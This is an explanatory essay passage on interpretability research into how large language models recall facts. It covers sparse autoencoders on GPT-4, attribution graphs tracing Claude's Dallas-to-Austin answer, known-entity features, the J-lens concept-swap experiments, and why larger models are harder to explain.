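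To measure how much of GPT-4 these features capture, Gao and colleagues replaced the original vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and let the later layers run as usual. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the vectors to zero, a change that ruins the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's loss is normally 2.00 and rises to 2.18 with the reconstructions and 12.00 with zeros. The reconstructions avoid 9.82 of the 10 points of possible damage, or 98.2 percent, but the remaining 0.18 can still be the difference between a leading model and a much weaker one.

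This loss matters for recall because an SAE may miss rare features first. When GPT-4 runs on reconstructed vectors, it might still place the Eiffel Tower in France but no longer give the location of an obscure chapel. Gao and colleagues also report that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations of the features that SAEs did find, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* adds that researchers lack good ways to check whether an interpretation is valid.

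Shortly before, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In a blog post of the same title, Willison places Sonnet midway between the inexpensive Haiku and the "GPT-4-class Opus", so it was probably somewhat less capable than GPT-4. One feature he highlights responds to sycophantic praise.

According to its abstract, *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. This partly answers the worry that SAE features merely reflect patterns in the words, as they may in a network with random weights. A feature that responded to the tower's English name, its Chinese name and a photograph of it could hardly be detecting a spelling. Templeton and colleagues also steered the model's behaviour by changing features.

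Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest SAE were alive, meaning they became active at least once in a long sample of text, so the total overstates how much researchers found. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in a medium-sized model probably refers to this SAE. If so, and if his guess of a billion concepts is right, researchers had found closer to 1 percent of the concepts than 3 percent.

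A list of features at one layer also doesn't show how they are connected, for example whether "Eiffel Tower" activates "France".

### How an attribution graph gets from Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the results, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, ending at the model's answer. The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Building and testing the graph takes five steps.

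1. *Build a replacement model.* The researchers train a second network to imitate Claude's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. In this study it has 30 million features across all layers.
2. *Add error terms.* The imitation is imperfect, so on each prompt they add whatever is missing from each MLP layer's output. They also copy Claude's attention weights instead of modelling them.
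3. *Calculate the influences.* Starting from "Austin", they work out how much each active feature contributed to the answer and to the other features.
4. *Prune and group.* They delete features and connections that contribute little, then group related features by hand. All the features about Texas, for example, become one node.
5. *Intervene in the real model.* The graph describes the replacement model, so they change the same features in Claude itself and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

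The second network in the first step is a transcoder, which reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vector it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders because an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons. Tracing such a feature through an MLP layer means following all those neurons, each with its own non-linear response. A transcoder replaces the layer with a wider one in which only a few units are active at a time, so there are far fewer units to trace.

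Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to every later MLP layer as well as their own. For the third layer, for example, it computes

MLP₃ ≈ D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

Here f₁ is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the vectors those features add at layer 3. The other terms are defined the same way. The error term for layer 3 is the difference between the two sides. Adding it back preserves the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains.

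With the attention weights fixed, one feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by a constant for that connection. An invented example shows what might activate a feature that makes the model say "Austin":

| Source | Activation × constant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas", directly | 5 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | | 0.3 |
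| Total | | 4.0 |

Nobody can interpret the error terms, which contribute 0.3 of this feature's total input of 4.0, so 7.5 percent of the input is unexplained. If the error terms contributed 2.0 and "Texas" only 0.3, the total would be the same, but half of it would be unexplained.

The real graph has two paths that converge on "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and in the other, features for "capital" activate features that make the model say a capital. It also has a more direct path to "Austin" alongside the two-step route.

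Lindsey and colleagues tested this graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in Claude. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is strong evidence that Claude uses the state to find the capital, because if it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state shouldn't produce the new state's capital.

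Some agreements with the graph are more informative than others, because their method of intervening holds earlier layers fixed, which guarantees that some effects on other features will match the prediction. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes but say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is an informal estimate, so it doesn't mean the method would explain a quarter of a model's facts.

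Even on the Dallas prompt, the graph leaves out much of what an explanation of recall should include. It doesn't show why attention heads attend to particular words, although heads play a large part in extracting attributes in smaller models. It also represents the step from Dallas to Texas as a connection between features in the replacement model. This shows that one concept leads to the other, but not how Claude's own neurons carry out the lookup.

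The transcoder may help researchers list a model's facts without prompting it. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how features influence each other across prompts in general. They started from a feature for harmful requests, followed these connections backwards, and often found features for particular kinds of harm. Researchers could similarly start from a feature for "France" and look for landmarks among the features that activate it. The list would omit any landmark without a feature of its own, but it would still be closer to an inventory than anything patching can provide.

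### Recognising a known name

Some findings from small models have carried over to larger ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, used SAEs to find features for known and unknown entities in Gemma, a family of small open models from Google. These features affected whether the model treated questions about an entity as answerable. Lindsey and colleagues found corresponding features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of the mechanism around them.

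Claude did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologised instead of guessing. The attribution graph suggests that declining to answer is the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

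When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, once chess. Suppressing those features on the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues think they found only part of the mechanism.

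The same features may explain some of the model's false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several features for known names and answers were weakly active, presumably because Claude recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

The finding that models recognise known names is therefore better established than most findings about recall. It appeared in two model families studied with different tools, and interventions in both changed the models' behaviour. In Pythia, too, known athletes' names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. But a model can recognise a name without being able to recall a particular fact about it, as the answer about Karpathy shows.

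### Swapping France for China

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, the read-out tool that Shone and Dunlap later used on neurons. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens first applies a correction for the layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here h is the vector, W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the usual rescaling step. The matrix J describes how a small change at this layer affects the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The formula gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If J left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

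Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. The paper defines J-space as what a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together. J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations.

The experiment closest to factual recall changed the model's representation of the country in prompts such as "the capital of France is". The researchers swapped the amounts of the "France" and "China" directions in the model's vector at every position in a band of middle layers. A vector with 6 units of France and 1 of China would then have 1 of France and 6 of China, with everything else unchanged. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language and continent when the prompts asked for those of France. The parts of the model that produce these answers can evidently all use the same representation of the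 country.

This worked less reliably across a wider range of subjects. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first 76 times, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Results were best for countries and poor for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the read-out before the swap.

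The successful swaps also complicate the three-step account of recall. On that account, the early layers would already have added "Paris" at the word "France" before the swap. The new answer suggests that later layers can still look up a country's capital, which would fit Hochman and colleagues' finding of deeper alternative paths in smaller models. Alternatively, the "China" direction may already contain some of "Beijing". The paper tested for this problem on other prompts, which require an unspoken intermediate step. One asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the direction for the intermediate concept probably did not just encode the answer.

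These swaps worked in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence against the claim that larger models must be harder to interpret.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position in a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark used with Chinchilla, hardly changed. The paper classifies one-step factual recall as a task the model can do without the J-space.

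That conclusion needs a qualification, because the modified model scored well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Multiple choice is easier because the right answer is already in the prompt. Trivia questions also often describe their subject instead of naming it, so the model may have to identify the subject first. A prompt that names the Eiffel Tower and asks for its country is probably simple enough for the model to answer despite the suppression.

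This is consistent with the France-to-China swap, because a model may be able to recall a capital from information outside the J-space yet give the wrong one when someone inserts another country. But the suppression results suggest a limit on what the J-lens can reveal about recall, since the lookup may happen largely outside the part of the model it reads. The read-outs are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. In Llama and Qwen, the retrieval paths that Hochman and colleagues found first usually ended within about the first quarter. If Claude retrieves facts at a similar depth, the J-lens will mostly show the results of a lookup rather than the lookup itself.

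### Why larger models are harder to explain

The scaling objection combines several obstacles with different remedies, and the most straightforward obstacle is the amount of computation. Gao and colleagues found that the text needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. Going from 16 million to a billion features would therefore take about 15 times as much text. Each token also takes more computation to process when there are more features, so the total computation would grow about 900-fold. They say that this trend must break down at some point, so the estimate is only a rough guide. Some methods need much less computation. The J-lens, for example, needs only one matrix per layer and 1,000 prompts.

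The methods need a lot of computation partly because large models represent so many things. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. OpenAI suggests that mapping every concept in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features. This supports the sceptics' premise that larger models have more parts to explain, although most of those features will be irrelevant to recalling a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

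Human labour may become the tighter limit. Lieberum and colleagues called their manual analysis very labour intensive and wanted future work to automate it. Attribution graphs automate the search for influential features, but people still have to group and interpret those features, and each graph covers only one prompt. At an hour per graph, one person would need about 500 working years to study a million landmarks with one graph each. It would take less time if one mechanism handled many landmarks or if AI agents interpreted the graphs.

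More computation and labour would not necessarily make the explanations faithful to the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a problem with the kind of transcoder used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a toy model whose real computation was known, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of separate one-step connections, which reproduced the model's behaviour but explained it wrongly. Training the transcoder to keep few features active, as is usual, encouraged this because skipping intermediate steps takes fewer features. The paper has only preliminary evidence that the same thing happens in real language models, and a LessWrong post about the research describes it as a one-week project.

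This error would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them. It therefore casts more doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the step through Texas, which the swap to California also supports. It could also make a route from the Eiffel Tower through Paris to France look like a direct link. An explanation of recall has to distinguish the two, so researchers would need to change "Paris" in the real model before trusting such a graph.

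These results are hard to check because the weights of GPT-4 and Claude aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the interventions. OpenAI released its code, a viewer for its GPT-4 features, and SAEs for open models. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs. Researchers can use these to inspect the results, but not to run new experiments on GPT-4 or Claude.

Independent work has therefore used smaller models. Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists open cross-layer transcoders for models such as Llama 3.2 1B. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the newer method on an open model.

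Larger open models would allow a better test, and researchers can already study neurons in some of them, as Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B shows. The France-to-China swap would suit a comparison of small and large models from one open family because it needs neither a transcoder nor a long list of features.
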